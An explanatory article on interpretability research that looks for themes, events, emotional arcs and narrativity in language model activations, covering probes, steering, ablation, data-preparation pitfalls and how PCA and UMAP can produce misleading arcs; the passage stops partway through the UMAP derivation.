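# Finding narrative and thematic structure in language model activations

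## Activations, stories and what would count as finding one in the other

Language models are programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, and in doing so they have learned to write stories. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a model computes its predictions from the text it is given. In 2025 and 2026, several interpretability groups recorded the numbers that a model computes while it reads or writes a story, and searched them for themes, genres, emotional arcs, breaks between events, and events that the text has not reached yet. They took their idea of what a story consists of mostly from narratology, the academic study of narrative form.

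### What a model computes as it reads

A model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector (a list of numbers) for each one. That vector then goes through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which works on one token position at a time. Neither step overwrites the vector. Each reads it, computes something and adds the result:

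new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

The residual stream is the running sum at each token position. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the latest position into a probability for every possible next token.

An activation is the list of numbers at one token and one layer. Most studies of stories take activations from the residual stream, because every later layer reads from it. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) uses Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model whose residual stream is 3,584 numbers wide. At that width, a story of a hundred tokens passing through thirty layers yields three thousand activations, or more than ten million numbers.

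In these models, an activation depends only on the text up to that point. Any information that the activation at the end of a story's third sentence holds about the fourth is therefore a prediction based on the first three.

### Directions, regions and curved surfaces

Single entries in an activation often mean little on their own, so researchers look for patterns across many entries. The simplest is a direction, which is a fixed vector *d* in activation space. The score *h* · *d* = *h*₁*d*₁ + *h*₂*d*₂ + … measures how far an activation *h* lies along *d*. Under the linear representation hypothesis, as *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) states it, a high-level property corresponds at least roughly to one direction, and the score rises or falls steadily with the amount of the property in the text.

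Finding a candidate direction can take little more than averaging. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling a given emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. This gave them one vector per emotion, such as "desperate" or "calm".

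*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) attributes to Jiang and colleagues the argument that next-token prediction, together with the tendencies of gradient descent (the procedure that trains the network), favours representing meaning along straight lines, or directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) adds that much of a network's arithmetic is linear, so features that lie along directions pass through it with little distortion. The same paper also collects the counter-evidence and concludes that the strong claim that every feature is a clean and universal direction is almost certainly false. Only some concepts fit a direction well over a useful range.

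A concept might instead occupy a region of activation space. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) modelled this space as overlapping clouds, each with a centre and ten directions of local variation. They fitted up to 32,000 clouds to 100 million activations from each of two open models. Some clouds were narrow and held one word, such as "in", across many contexts, and others were broad and covered a whole subject, such as films or emotions. With more clouds, those in Gemma-2-2B became mostly narrow, while those in Llama-3.1-8B stayed mostly broad. Someone using the same method and texts to look for themes could plausibly find them as regions in Llama but find mainly individual words in Gemma.

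The remaining option is a curved surface, or manifold. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents its running count of the characters in a line of text along a curve, which it twists to estimate how much room is left. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect curves. It reports a result by Modell and colleagues that if a concept maps onto its representation continuously and one-to-one, the representation has the same topology as the concept, so the days of the week would form a loop. How far a story has progressed is also a continuous quantity, so it is reasonable to expect a curve there too, though this is only a guess.

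### What there is to find in a story

"Narrative structure" covers a good many things, and they sit at very different distances from the words on the page. Take this story:

> Ruth had driven the number 9 bus for twenty years and never missed a shift. On Friday the depot told her the route would close that night. She drove the last run with the radio off and spoke to nobody. At the final stop an old man stayed in his seat and said he had been riding with her since her first week. She started the engine again. They went round once more, past the dark depot, with every light on the bus turned on.

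| Level, from local to global | In the bus story |
|---|---|
| Topic words | *bus*, *route*, *depot*, *engine* |
| Style | Plain sentences in the past tense, few adjectives |
| Genre | Realist short fiction |
| Theme | Loyalty, or the end of a working life; the text names neither |
| Emotional tone | Low in the third sentence, warm by the sixth |
| Characters | Ruth and the old man; every "she" and "her" has to attach to Ruth |
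| Events and their boundaries | The announcement, the man staying put, the engine starting; a new scene opens at the final stop |
| Plot arc | A loss, a low point, then a small act of defiance |
| Coherence | Each sentence is possible given the ones before it |
| Narrativity | High: the text is a story through and through |

These levels vary together, which makes them hard to distinguish in activations. Stories about loyalty use different words from stories about revenge, so a method that detects the words will seem to have detected the theme. Small edits can separate the levels. Replacing the fifth sentence with "She had never learned to drive" barely changes the topic but destroys the coherence. Another edit keeps the vocabulary but turns the story into a notice, which has almost no narrativity: "The number 9 route closes on Friday. The last bus leaves the depot at 23.10 and calls at every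 stop."

Events are also hard to define. In a plot, an event is a change of state that matters to what follows. Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, needed something that annotators could mark, so they counted only bounded occurrences at a particular time that happen to someone or something, and excluded negated, hypothetical and future events. By that rule, "drove" and "started" count. The closing of the route, which the whole story depends on, does not count because it is still in the future when the depot mentions it.

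### Genette and Herman

Much of the vocabulary in these studies goes back to the French theorist Gérard Genette, who separated the story, the discourse and the narrating. *Narrative Constitution* (2010), a handbook entry by Scheffel, gives the French terms as *histoire*, *récit* and *narration*. The story is what happened, in the order it happened. Here, the old man boards in Ruth's first week, and the route closes twenty years later. The discourse is the text that tells the story, in which the man's first ride doesn't appear until the fourth sentence. The narrating is the act of telling, here by an unnamed narrator who is outside the events and looking back on them.

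Piper and Bagga (2024), in *Using Large Language Models for Understanding Narrative Discourse*, point out that the English terms are confusing. Critics use "discourse" for the text's structure, but Genette's "narrative discourse" also covered the relations between all three parts of narrative. Piper and Bagga suggest "structure" for the narrower sense. The distinction helps sort computational work. A study that groups novels by theme is about the story, while one that traces a plot arc through changing sentiment is about structure, and success at one is little evidence of success at the other.

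The other main source is the narratologist David Herman's *Basic Elements of Narrative* (2009), which gives four elements. A narrative is tied to the occasion of its telling and presents particular events unfolding over time. Those events disturb a storyworld, the mental model of people, places and situations that a reader builds from the text. The narrative also conveys what living through the events is like. Texts have these elements to varying degrees. Herman contrasts a story about emotion, a woman's account of running from a glowing orange ball, with an encyclopaedia entry on emotion, which is not a story.

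By the time Herman's scheme reaches the language-model studies it has changed shape. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, define narrativity as a number from 1 to 5:

narrativity = mean(agency, event sequencing, world building)

The scale omits the occasion of telling and replaces "what it's like" with agency, the prominence of agents who experience and respond to events. Both changes are sensible for scoring short passages out of context. But averaging the ratings can give the same score to a brisk police report, which has events but little description, and a detailed description in which little happens.

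Treating narrativity as a number is a choice. Abbott's handbook article *Narrativity* distinguishes a fixed sense of the word, meaning whatever makes narrative narrative, from a scalar sense, in which one text has more narrativity than another. The activation studies need the scalar sense, and Johnson and colleagues offer some support for it. They scored about 13 million passages of web text, from a corpus built for training language models, on features of agency, setting and events. They found that narrative qualities varied by degree along several partly separate dimensions. Topic explained rather little of this variation, since scores varied 92% as much among documents on the same topic as across the whole collection.

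Readers do not always agree on the scores, either. When Piper and Bagga had three trained students label ten passages per feature, all three agreed on eight of the ten for dialogue and on none for concreteness. There is little reason to expect a model's activations to match a label more closely than readers' labels match each other.

### Why next-word prediction might lead to any of this

During this training, a model's only task is to predict the next token. It is never told what a plot is, but some narrative knowledge helps it predict stories. After "At the final stop an old man stayed in his seat", a good guess about Ruth's next action depends on who she is, how she feels and what she has just lost. Sofroniew and colleagues argue that a desperate character will choose differently from a calm one, so a representation of the character's emotional state helps to predict the text. The same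 reasoning extends to scene breaks and genre. This is a reason to expect such representations, but it doesn't show that a model has them, since it might get most of the benefit from simpler cues such as common word sequences.

### Visible, decodable, used

Suppose a researcher runs a thousand stories through a model, reduces each one's activations to two coordinates with a method such as PCA or UMAP, and sees the tragedies bunched on the left of the plot. That a pattern is visible is the weakest claim a study can make, because the plot also depends on which layer the researcher chose, how they averaged the tokens and which reduction method they used. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) treat such measurement choices as part of the evidence for any interpretation.

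A property is decodable if a stated method, typically a simple classifier called a linear probe, can predict it from activations better than a stated baseline. This is a stronger claim than a picture can support, because the prediction can be tested on new stories and fail. The choice of baseline matters a great deal. If the tragedies in the sample contain more funerals, a program that only counts words will also spot them, so the fair comparison is with a predictor that sees the same text but none of the activations.

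A probe can win a fair comparison even if the model does not use the information the probe detects. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which models encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require, and others in which a probe's accuracy did not correspond to how much the information affected the model's behaviour.

The strongest claim is that the model uses the property, meaning that its computation depends on it. A shape in a plot of activations doesn't show whether the model uses that shape. Hindupur and colleagues give an unusually clear example, with numbers in place of stories. They asked Qwen which of two numbers was larger. The activations for the numbers form a curve in a PCA plot, but the model relied largely on a single straight direction to compare them. The researchers tested this by copying parts of activations from one run into another, for example from a run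 on 60 and 10 into a run on 3 and 10. Copying only the component along that direction could change which number the model picked. Hindupur and colleagues limit their claim to comparison, and the character-counting work found a model that does use its curve.

Testing whether a model uses information in its activations means intervening while it runs. Steering adds a vector to the activations to see whether that direction can change the model's behaviour. Ablation switches off a component or feature to see what gets worse without it.

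Steering and ablation results are both easy to over-read. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, re-examined a published feature that responds to unfamiliar names and, when strongly steered, makes a model decline to answer. When they set the feature to values that ordinary inputs produce, the model's behaviour barely changed. The earlier steering had pushed the feature well outside its normal range, where the effect may have little to do with how the model ordinarily works. With ablation, a small effect does not prove that the model wasn't using the removed part, because later parts of the network can partly compensate for it, as Hu and colleagues note. A large effect might only mean that the model is damaged in general, so Liu, Joshi and colleagues compare their ablations with random ones of the same size. Even if switching off a set of features impairs the model's handling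 of stories in particular, those features could have any of several functions, from keeping track of Ruth to handling past-tense verbs.

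## Turning stories into activation data

Before visualizing or probing activations, researchers have to choose the stories, run them through a model and decide which activations to keep. Several of these choices can produce a pattern that looks like plot or theme but has another cause.

### Human or generated, read or written

Human stories that differ in theme usually differ in vocabulary too, and often in sentence length and date. Researchers can instead have a language model write stories to their specifications. For *What are They Thinking?* (2026), Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues wanted short texts that differed only in whether a concept such as ambition was present. They took sentences from old books as templates and had GPT-4o write two versions of each. In one pair, Jake announces that he aims to reach a million followers, while Sarah posts that she needs the followers to see something.

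Liu and colleagues cite studies that found generated stories repeat content and vary less than human ones. Generated tragedies may therefore cluster tightly largely because they are nearly the same story.

Researchers can also choose whether to record the model reading a story or writing one. *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati, et al., 2026) recorded a model as it read finished stories. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim, et al., 2026) gave four models the prompt "Write a long story" and saved their activations as they wrote. The model does the same computation at each token either way, so feeding a generated story back to it after the original prompt should produce practically the same activations. But a model can only predict the next sentence of someone else's story, whereas it chooses the next sentence of its own, so its activations while writing might contain some preparation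 for that choice.

Activations might also contain information about how much text remains. *How Much is Left?* (2026) trained linear probes on a small model, Qwen3-4B, as it answered school mathematics problems, and the probes could estimate how many tokens of the answer remained. If the same holds for fiction, a probe for an approaching climax could succeed by detecting that the text is nearly over.

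Researchers must also choose between a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and a chat model, which has been further trained to follow instructions. Liu and colleagues used base models, and had to adjust the sampling method to limit repetitive and broken output. Chat models write on request, but their input needs a template of special tokens around the text, which is easy to get wrong. In the template that *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) used, the last token is a line break that is identical for every input. Probes on that line break reached about 93% accuracy, compared with 99.2% on the last token of the actual content. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a less obvious error, in which the software inserted the start-of-text token twice. A probe on the model Mistral then performed at chance, and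 fixing the error changed both the score and the choice of layer.

### Which tokens to keep

Most of the story studies record the last token of a sentence, which is usually a full stop. Attention in these models only reaches backwards, so the full stop is the first position at which the whole sentence is available. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from the activation at its full stop. Across seven models, it reproduced simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet" perfectly, and it usually reproduced more than half of a set of complicated sentences word for word. The test used single sentences, so it doesn't show that the last full stop of a long story retains the opening.

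Models also differ in how much they rely on punctuation. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) found that the preceding text was easiest to reconstruct from punctuation and words like "the", while nouns were among the hardest tokens to reconstruct it from. But when *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) blanked out nearly everything except full stops and question marks, GPT-2 could still answer questions from its later layers, while in Gemma no layer's punctuation was both sufficient and necessary for answering them.

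Jung and colleagues instead recorded activations at the ends of events, meaning the ends of sentences where something in the plot has just changed. A single token can contain both a full stop and the story text that follows it, so they discarded activations from such tokens.

The main alternative is to average the activations over a passage. If word *w* occurs *n*(*w*) times among *N* words, then

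average activation = Σ (*n*(*w*) / *N*) × (mean activation of *w* in this passage)

In the bus story, "the" accounts for 9 of the 85 words and "depot" for 2, so "the" gets four and a half times the weight in the average. At layer 0, before any attention, each word has a fixed vector in models like Llama, so the average depends only on how often each word appears. That can be enough to find a concept. Abdelwahab and colleagues detected ambition with 87% accuracy from layer-0 averages, compared with about 50% from the last token alone.

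For short texts, the average also beat the last token in most later layers, and *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) reports a weaker signal from last tokens. The last token worked better for long stories. Abdelwahab and colleagues generated 32-sentence stories in which only two sentences involved the concept. With last-token activations, the probe's output rose at those two sentences and fell afterwards. With a running average, the rise and fall disappeared because the other thirty sentences diluted the signal. Averages therefore suit short passages with one label, while the last token of each sentence is better for tracking anything that changes during a story.

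### Which layer, and how many numbers

Individual words are easier to identify from early layers than from later ones. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) probed 25 models for the base form of each word, such as "walk" for "walked". In English, linear probes identified it with 80% to 100% accuracy in early layers. Accuracy fell in deeper layers, although larger models retained more of it. A cluster of stories in an early layer is therefore more likely to reflect shared vocabulary than a cluster in a later layer.

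No layer is best for everything. Jung and colleagues chose one layer per model by its score on a separate set of stories, and the chosen layers were between about a third and three fifths of the way up. The separate set matters because the best test score among 64 layers is partly due to luck.

Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, each with activations 4,096 numbers wide. A story of 15 sentences, recorded at every sentence end, gives

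15 × 32 × 4,096 = 1,966,080 numbers

At two bytes per number, a thousand such stories take up about four gigabytes, which is manageable. With only two hundred stories, there are 3,000 points per layer, fewer than the 4,096 dimensions. A linear probe can then fit almost any labels on its training data, including random ones, so only its score on new stories is informative.

### Where the labels come from

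Labels can come from human readers, another language model, or the model under study. Human labels support the most interesting claim, that activations track something readers perceive, but they are expensive and imprecise. Liu and colleagues had 394 passages that three trained annotators had rated for narrativity on a five-point scale. The ratings differed from the annotators' shared mean by an average of 0.41 points.

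Liu and colleagues used three language models to rate another 13,530 passages. A probe trained on such labels shows that one model's activations predict what other models would label as narrative. This is circular because language models learn from much the same web text and might share associations with a theme that readers don't. Suppose that both the labelling model and the studied model associate any faithful dog with loyalty. The labelling model will mark the dog stories "loyalty", the studied model's activations will separate them from the rest, and the probe will score well even if readers see that theme in only half of the dog stories.

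Checks against human ratings reduce the problem but don't remove it. The three raters' overall scores correlated at 0.88 to 0.90 with the human averages. However, the passages ranged from fairy tales to legal contracts, so a rater could reach a high correlation while ordering the fairy tales poorly among themselves. Liu and colleagues had a better safeguard: they used the machine labels only to select parts of the models, then tested those parts on the human-rated passages. They also used two other models to score generated text, so that no model scored the results of a selection it had helped to make. Some overlap remained, since one of the labelling models and one of the models under study were both Gemma models.

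To check their machine-labelled events, Jung and colleagues mixed them with decoys and showed them to three people, and a majority accepted 91.9% of the real events. Abdelwahab and colleagues revised their labelling prompt until it agreed with human labels on more than 90% of at least 360 examples per concept. They note that the human labellers were students, that some examples were quite subjective, and that they don't know how much error remained. Even a small error rate can matter if the errors fall on texts where a theme appears without its usual vocabulary, or the vocabulary without the theme, because those texts could show which of the two the activations represent.

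Bigelow and colleagues had the model they were studying rate each emotion from 0 to 10 after every sentence, and they used these ratings as labels. This avoids any mismatch between a labeling model and the studied model, and it connects the activations to something the model does. However, it can't show that a story is actually sad, because a model that consistently misread every story could still produce activations that predicted its ratings perfectly.

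### Position and length

GPT-2 has a learned vector for each position in a text, which it adds to the input. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* averaged GPT-2's activations over many book passages and plotted them by position, and they formed a winding curve. A story's activations plotted this way would appear to follow a path regardless of what happened in the story.

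Newer models mostly use rotary encoding, which gives attention only the distance between two tokens. This weakens the effect in some architectures. In the small bidirectional models of *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026), probes recovered position almost perfectly with learned position vectors but poorly with rotary encoding. However, *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) traced two ways in which position gets back into models that attend only backwards. Later tokens spread their attention over more predecessors, and the first token, which can attend only to itself, sends a recognisable signal to the rest. The Llama plots in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* still have a long tail of early positions that leads into a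 dense cloud.

Position can also predict labels without any activations. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) examined which of an AI agent's actions depended on which earlier ones. A predictor using five numbers, mostly describing the actions' positions in the sequence, reached an AUROC of 0.792. AUROC is the chance that a predictor scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Stories may be just as regular, with low points late and reconciliations at the end.

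Text length causes similar trouble. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) probed for dubious claims about research methods. The dubious claims were shorter, and length alone identified them with an AUROC of 0.81. The study then found the direction in activation space that best predicted length and removed each activation's component along it. The probe's average score on new subject areas fell from 0.92 to 0.79, so length explained only part of the result. In fiction, Jung and colleagues found that a predictor given only the numbers of sentences and tokens so far guessed the type of the next event somewhat better than base rates did (0.541 against 0.472 for one model).

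The simplest remedy is to use stories of similar length and compare sentences at the same position, such as the third sentence of each. Researchers can also subtract the average activation at each position, but if most stories in the sample turn dark at sentence ten, subtracting that sentence's average also removes part of the signal for darkness.

### Words, extreme values and the shared mean

Recording activations only at sentence ends removes much of the variation in word identity, but some sentences end in question marks or closing quotation marks, so a cluster of "tense confrontations" might just be dialogue. Comparing full stops only with full stops avoids this problem. To control for the remaining differences in vocabulary, researchers can use pairs of texts with similar wording, as Abdelwahab and colleagues attempted, or a text-only baseline.

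A few entries in an activation can also be enormous. Li and Subramani measured values of around 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, against 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. Suppose one entry averages 8,000 with a standard deviation of 80, or 1%. Its variance is 6,400, while a thousand other entries with a standard deviation of 1 have a total variance of 1,000. PCA finds the directions of greatest variance, so its first coordinate would mostly reflect that one entry, which may have nothing to do with the story. Li and Subramani found that a handful of PCA components accounted for nearly all the variance in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, where the extreme values also appeared.

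The first token of a text often has an activation with extreme values. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), such activations point in nearly the same direction whatever the input. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* often leaves the first token out, or scales every activation to length 1. McCoy and colleagues instead standardised each entry by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Scaling to length 1 discards any information in an activation's size, while standardising gives an entry that barely varies as much influence as one that varies a lot.

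Activations also share a large common component. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averaged the activations of each vocabulary item in GPT-2. At the last layer, these averages lay only about 0.3 times as far from their common centre as the centre lay from zero. Take two activations, *m* + *a* and *m* + *b*, where *m* is the shared mean and *a* and *b* are 0.3 times as long, at right angles to *m* and to each other. Their cosine similarity, a standard measure of whether two vectors point the same way, is

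1 / (1 + 0.3²) ≈ 0.92

They look nearly identical, although everything specific to them is unrelated. Subtracting *m* first, which is called centring, brings the similarity down to 0.

Centring takes little computation and is usually sensible, but it does not improve every comparison. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compared a model's representations of demographic groups with survey data. Centring raised the overall correlation from 0.185 to 0.301 but lowered the correlation within each of the three types of group checked, and the study needed those within-type comparisons. With stories, centring might likewise make genres easier to tell apart without helping to distinguish one tragedy from another.

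### Splitting by story

A probe should be tested on stories it wasn't trained on, because sentences from the same story share details such as characters and settings. Suppose a researcher labels the activations at all six sentence ends in the bus story "loyalty", then randomly assigns four to the training set and two to the test set. The probe can learn to associate Ruth and a depot with loyalty, and so score well on the test set without learning anything that transfers to a story about a dog.

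The resulting errors can be large. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), probes scored close to a perfect 1.0 even in control conditions designed to contain no signal, because copies of the same activations were in both the training and test sets. Keeping the copies in the same set removed the leak. Leakage can also lower a score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* used pairs of near-identical texts with opposite labels. A random split gave an accuracy of 0.244, far worse than guessing, because each test text closely resembled a training text with the opposite label. Keeping the pairs together raised accuracy to 0.56. *LITcoder* (2025) found inflated scores when predicting the brain activity of people listening to stories, because shuffling had put neighbouring moments of a recording into both sets.

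All samples from a story should therefore go in the same split. Jung and colleagues used 300 stories per model for training, 100 for choosing settings and 100 for testing. They also calculated the means and standard deviations for scaling from the training stories alone. Balancing the data for topic or length doesn't remove the need to split by story. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) found that balancing topics in a collection of homepages fixed the topic problem but not the leak.

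The same grouping by story applies to error bars. In one test set, Jung and colleagues had 825 event ends from only 100 stories, so they estimated uncertainty by resampling whole stories. Splitting generated fiction by story may still leave near-copies of test stories in the training set under other titles if the model keeps reusing the same characters and settings. Researchers have to check for these near-copies separately.

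## How PCA and UMAP reduce activations to two dimensions, and what is lost

Researchers often plot activations, one per story or sentence, to look for patterns. A plot has two dimensions and an activation may have 4,096, so they first use dimensionality reduction, which replaces each activation with a few coordinates while preserving some chosen relation between the points. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions along which the activations vary most. UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) is designed to keep near neighbours close together. Each method loses different information, and each can turn data with no narrative structure into a shape that looks like a story arc or a set of genres.

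### PCA

PCA starts by subtracting the average activation from every activation, which leaves *N* centred vectors *x*₁, *x*₂, … *x*ₙ. The next step is to compute their covariance matrix:

*C* = (1/*N*) Σ *x*ᵢ*x*ᵢᵀ

The number in row *a* and column *b* of this matrix is the average product of entries *a* and *b* across the data. For any direction *d* of length 1, the scores *x*ᵢ · *d* have variance *d*ᵀ*Cd*. The direction with the largest variance satisfies

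*Cd* = λ*d*

This makes it an eigenvector of *C*, and the eigenvalue λ is the variance along it. The first principal component is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The second has the most variance of any direction at right angles to the first, and so on. A two-dimensional plot puts each activation at (*x* · *d*₁, *x* · *d*₂) and accounts for this share of the total variance:

variance explained = (λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + …)

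The plot leaves out all variation along the other components, including important differences that account for little of the total variance. Suppose tragedies score about +1 on some direction and comedies about −1, with a spread of only 0.1 within each genre. The direction separates the genres perfectly, but its variance is only about 1. If sentence length and the amount of dialogue produce variances of 10 and 5 along two other directions, and neither depends on genre, the plot will show length and dialogue, and the genres will overlap completely.

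*Diffusion Geometry for LLM internals* recorded activations from Gemma-2-2B as it read sums, products and powers of the same small numbers. In early layers, the three operations hardly separated along the top two principal components. A method based on which activations were close neighbours separated them much better in the same layers, so the activations already contained information about the operation, but it wasn't yet a main source of variance.

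### How many directions one text uses

Two coordinates are also far fewer than a model seems to need for even a short text. In *Each Llama3-8b text uses a different "random" subspace of the activation space*, tailcalled (2024) put the vectors from every layer and token of one text into a single matrix and ranked its directions by size, which is roughly PCA without the centring. tailcalled then reran the model with each layer's output restricted to the *n* largest directions, and looked for the smallest *n* at which the model gave the text as high a probability as before. A few repetitive sentences about the meaning of life needed 1,886 of the 4,096 directions.

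tailcalled compared the subspaces of four texts: the one on the meaning of life, one on relativity, a message congratulating a team, and a list of English words with French translations. The overlap between any two was within about 1% of what random subspaces of the same sizes would give. (Two random subspaces that each take up half of the space overlap in about a quarter of it.) The texts therefore did not seem to share particular directions, such as ones for English grammar. In a larger run on 1,291 texts that the model generated without a prompt, even the least-used direction belonged to the subspaces of about half of the texts, so no direction seemed to be reserved for a particular subject.

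The author, a beginner who spent a few days testing one approach on one model, calls this "kind of a null result" and offers three possible explanations. Models may squeeze so many features into a limited number of dimensions that every text uses most of those dimensions. Pooling all the layers may have obscured meanings specific to one layer. Or the model may rely mostly on general-purpose reasoning that applies to any text. Some choices were also arbitrary, such as ranking directions by size instead of by their effect on predictions, and counting each direction as either used or unused. Most of the generated texts were mathematics problems, so the larger run has little to do with fiction.

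Even if the result holds up, there could still be a direction for loyalty or for narrativity, because two stories can use the same dimensions and have very different scores along a direction within them. The subspace of the meaning-of-life text also carried something of the topic, since the model wrote broken sentences about being happy when restricted to it, even without a prompt. The result is evidence against the idea that each theme has its own dimensions, which a researcher could isolate by running PCA on stories with that theme.

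### Arcs and waves that PCA produces by itself

Stories raise a further problem because their activations come in a sequence. PCA tends to turn sequences into arcs, even when they are random.

Take a six-sentence story, such as the bus story, and suppose that its activations contain no narrative information at all. Between one sentence end and the next, the activation moves one unit in a random direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random directions are almost exactly at right angles to one another, so the squared distance between two sentence ends is simply the number of steps between them. Running PCA on these six points gives the following coordinates:

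| Sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First component | −1.08 | −0.79 | −0.29 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 1.08 |
| Second component | 0.50 | 0.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The first component accounts for 64% of the variance and the second for 17%. Someone who didn't know that the data were random could easily mistake the first for progress through the story. The second looks like a fall followed by a recovery, which matches the mood of the bus story, low in the third sentence and warm by the sixth. But the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the same six points could also show a rise followed by a fall.

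Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out the general case. They were studying plots of how a network's weights change during training, but the mathematics applies to any random walk with many more dimensions than steps. For a long walk of *n* steps, the share of variance along component *k*, and the walk's position along it at step *t*, are

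share = 6 / (π²*k*²)

position ∝ cos(π*kt* / *n*)

The first three shares are therefore about 61%, 15% and 7%. The first three components are cosine waves of half a cycle, one cycle and one and a half cycles. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola, which is the arch in the small example. Other pairs give looping figures called Lissajous curves. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and found that the paths matched these curves closely.

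PCA can also produce waves from data that aren't random walks. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses a result by the neuroscientist Maxwell Shinn, who applied PCA to smooth signals that were shifted relative to one another. The components oscillated although the signals didn't. PCA produces an efficient description of the data, and slow waves efficiently describe almost anything that changes smoothly. Story activations may well change smoothly, since neighbouring sentences usually share characters, a setting and a tone.

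Unlike a pure random walk, real activations presumably don't wander ever further from where they started. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also analysed walks that are pulled back towards a centre, with a force proportional to their distance from it. The components were still waves, though making the pull stronger at every distance spread the variance over more of them. If the walk also drifts steadily in one direction, the first component captures the drift. A signal for position in the text could produce such a drift in stories.

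Arcs are also likely when there are far fewer points than dimensions, as with a single story of 15 sentences in 4,096 dimensions. If a researcher runs PCA on 15,000 sentence ends from a thousand stories, there are more points than dimensions, and individual stories needn't trace arcs in the shared plot. However, averaging the stories sentence by sentence reduces the data to 15 points again. The average of many random walks is a random walk with smaller steps, so PCA on those averages would produce the same arch. An average arc from a thousand stories can therefore still be an artefact.

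One way to tell whether an arch reflects the story or a random walk is to check where it turns. The arch from a random walk turns near the middle of the sequence, whatever happens in the story. If the path turns early in stories with an early crisis and late in stories with a late one, a random walk is no longer a good explanation.

Some curves reflect a real regularity. *Diffusion Geometry for LLM internals* reproduces a circle of the twelve months in a PCA plot of Gemma's activations, and cites work by Karkada and colleagues that explains it. How often two months' names appear in similar contexts depends mainly on how many months apart they are, and PCA turns that symmetry into waves, which together form a circle. The arch of a random walk has much the same mathematical origin, so the shape of a curve isn't enough to show whether it reflects a real regularity.

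### UMAP step by step

UMAP first builds a network of links between neighbouring points, then arranges the points in two dimensions so that linked points are close together. *UMAP* (McInnes, Healy and Melville, 2018) derives the method from topology, but the computation needs only distances and weights.

For each point, UMAP finds the *k* nearest other points and calls the distance to the closest one ρ. A neighbour at distance *d* gets the weight

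weight = exp(−(*d* − ρ) / σ)

The nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1, and more distant neighbours get smaller weights. The number σ sets how quickly the weights fall with distance, and UMAP chooses it separately for each point so that the weights add up to log₂(*k*).

Suppose a story has four neighbours at distances 1.0, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0. Then ρ is 1.0, and the weights must add up to log₂(4) = 2. The nearest neighbour contributes 1, which leaves

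exp(−0.2/σ) + exp(−0.5/σ) + exp(−1.0/σ) = 1

No simple formula gives σ, so the program tries values, halving the range each time, until the sum is right. Here σ is about 0.41.

| Distance | Distance beyond ρ | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.61 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.09 |

The released UMAP software differs slightly from the published formula. McInnes's *Source code for umap.umap_* counts each point as one of its own *k* neighbours, so *k* must be set to 5 to include four other points. The weights then add up to about 2.32.

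The two points in a pair often give each other different weights. Story A may have few neighbours and give story B a weight of 0.61, while B, in a more crowded region, gives A only 0.09. UMAP combines the two weights *a* and *b* into one:

*w* = *a* + *b* − *ab*

In this case *w* is about 0.65. If the weights were the probabilities of two independent links, *w* would be the probability that at least one exists. A strong weight in one direction is therefore enough to link two points.

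The last step is the layout. Two points at distance *r* on the page have a link strength *v*, which is near 1 when they are close and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

*v* = 1 / (1 + α*r*^(2β))

The constants α and β depend on a setting for how tightly points may pack together. UMAP then looks for positions that make *v* match *w* as well as possible, by minimising a cross-entropy summed over all pairs:

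cost = Σ [ *w* log(*w*/*v*) + (1 − *w*) log((1 − *w*)/(1 − *v*)) ]

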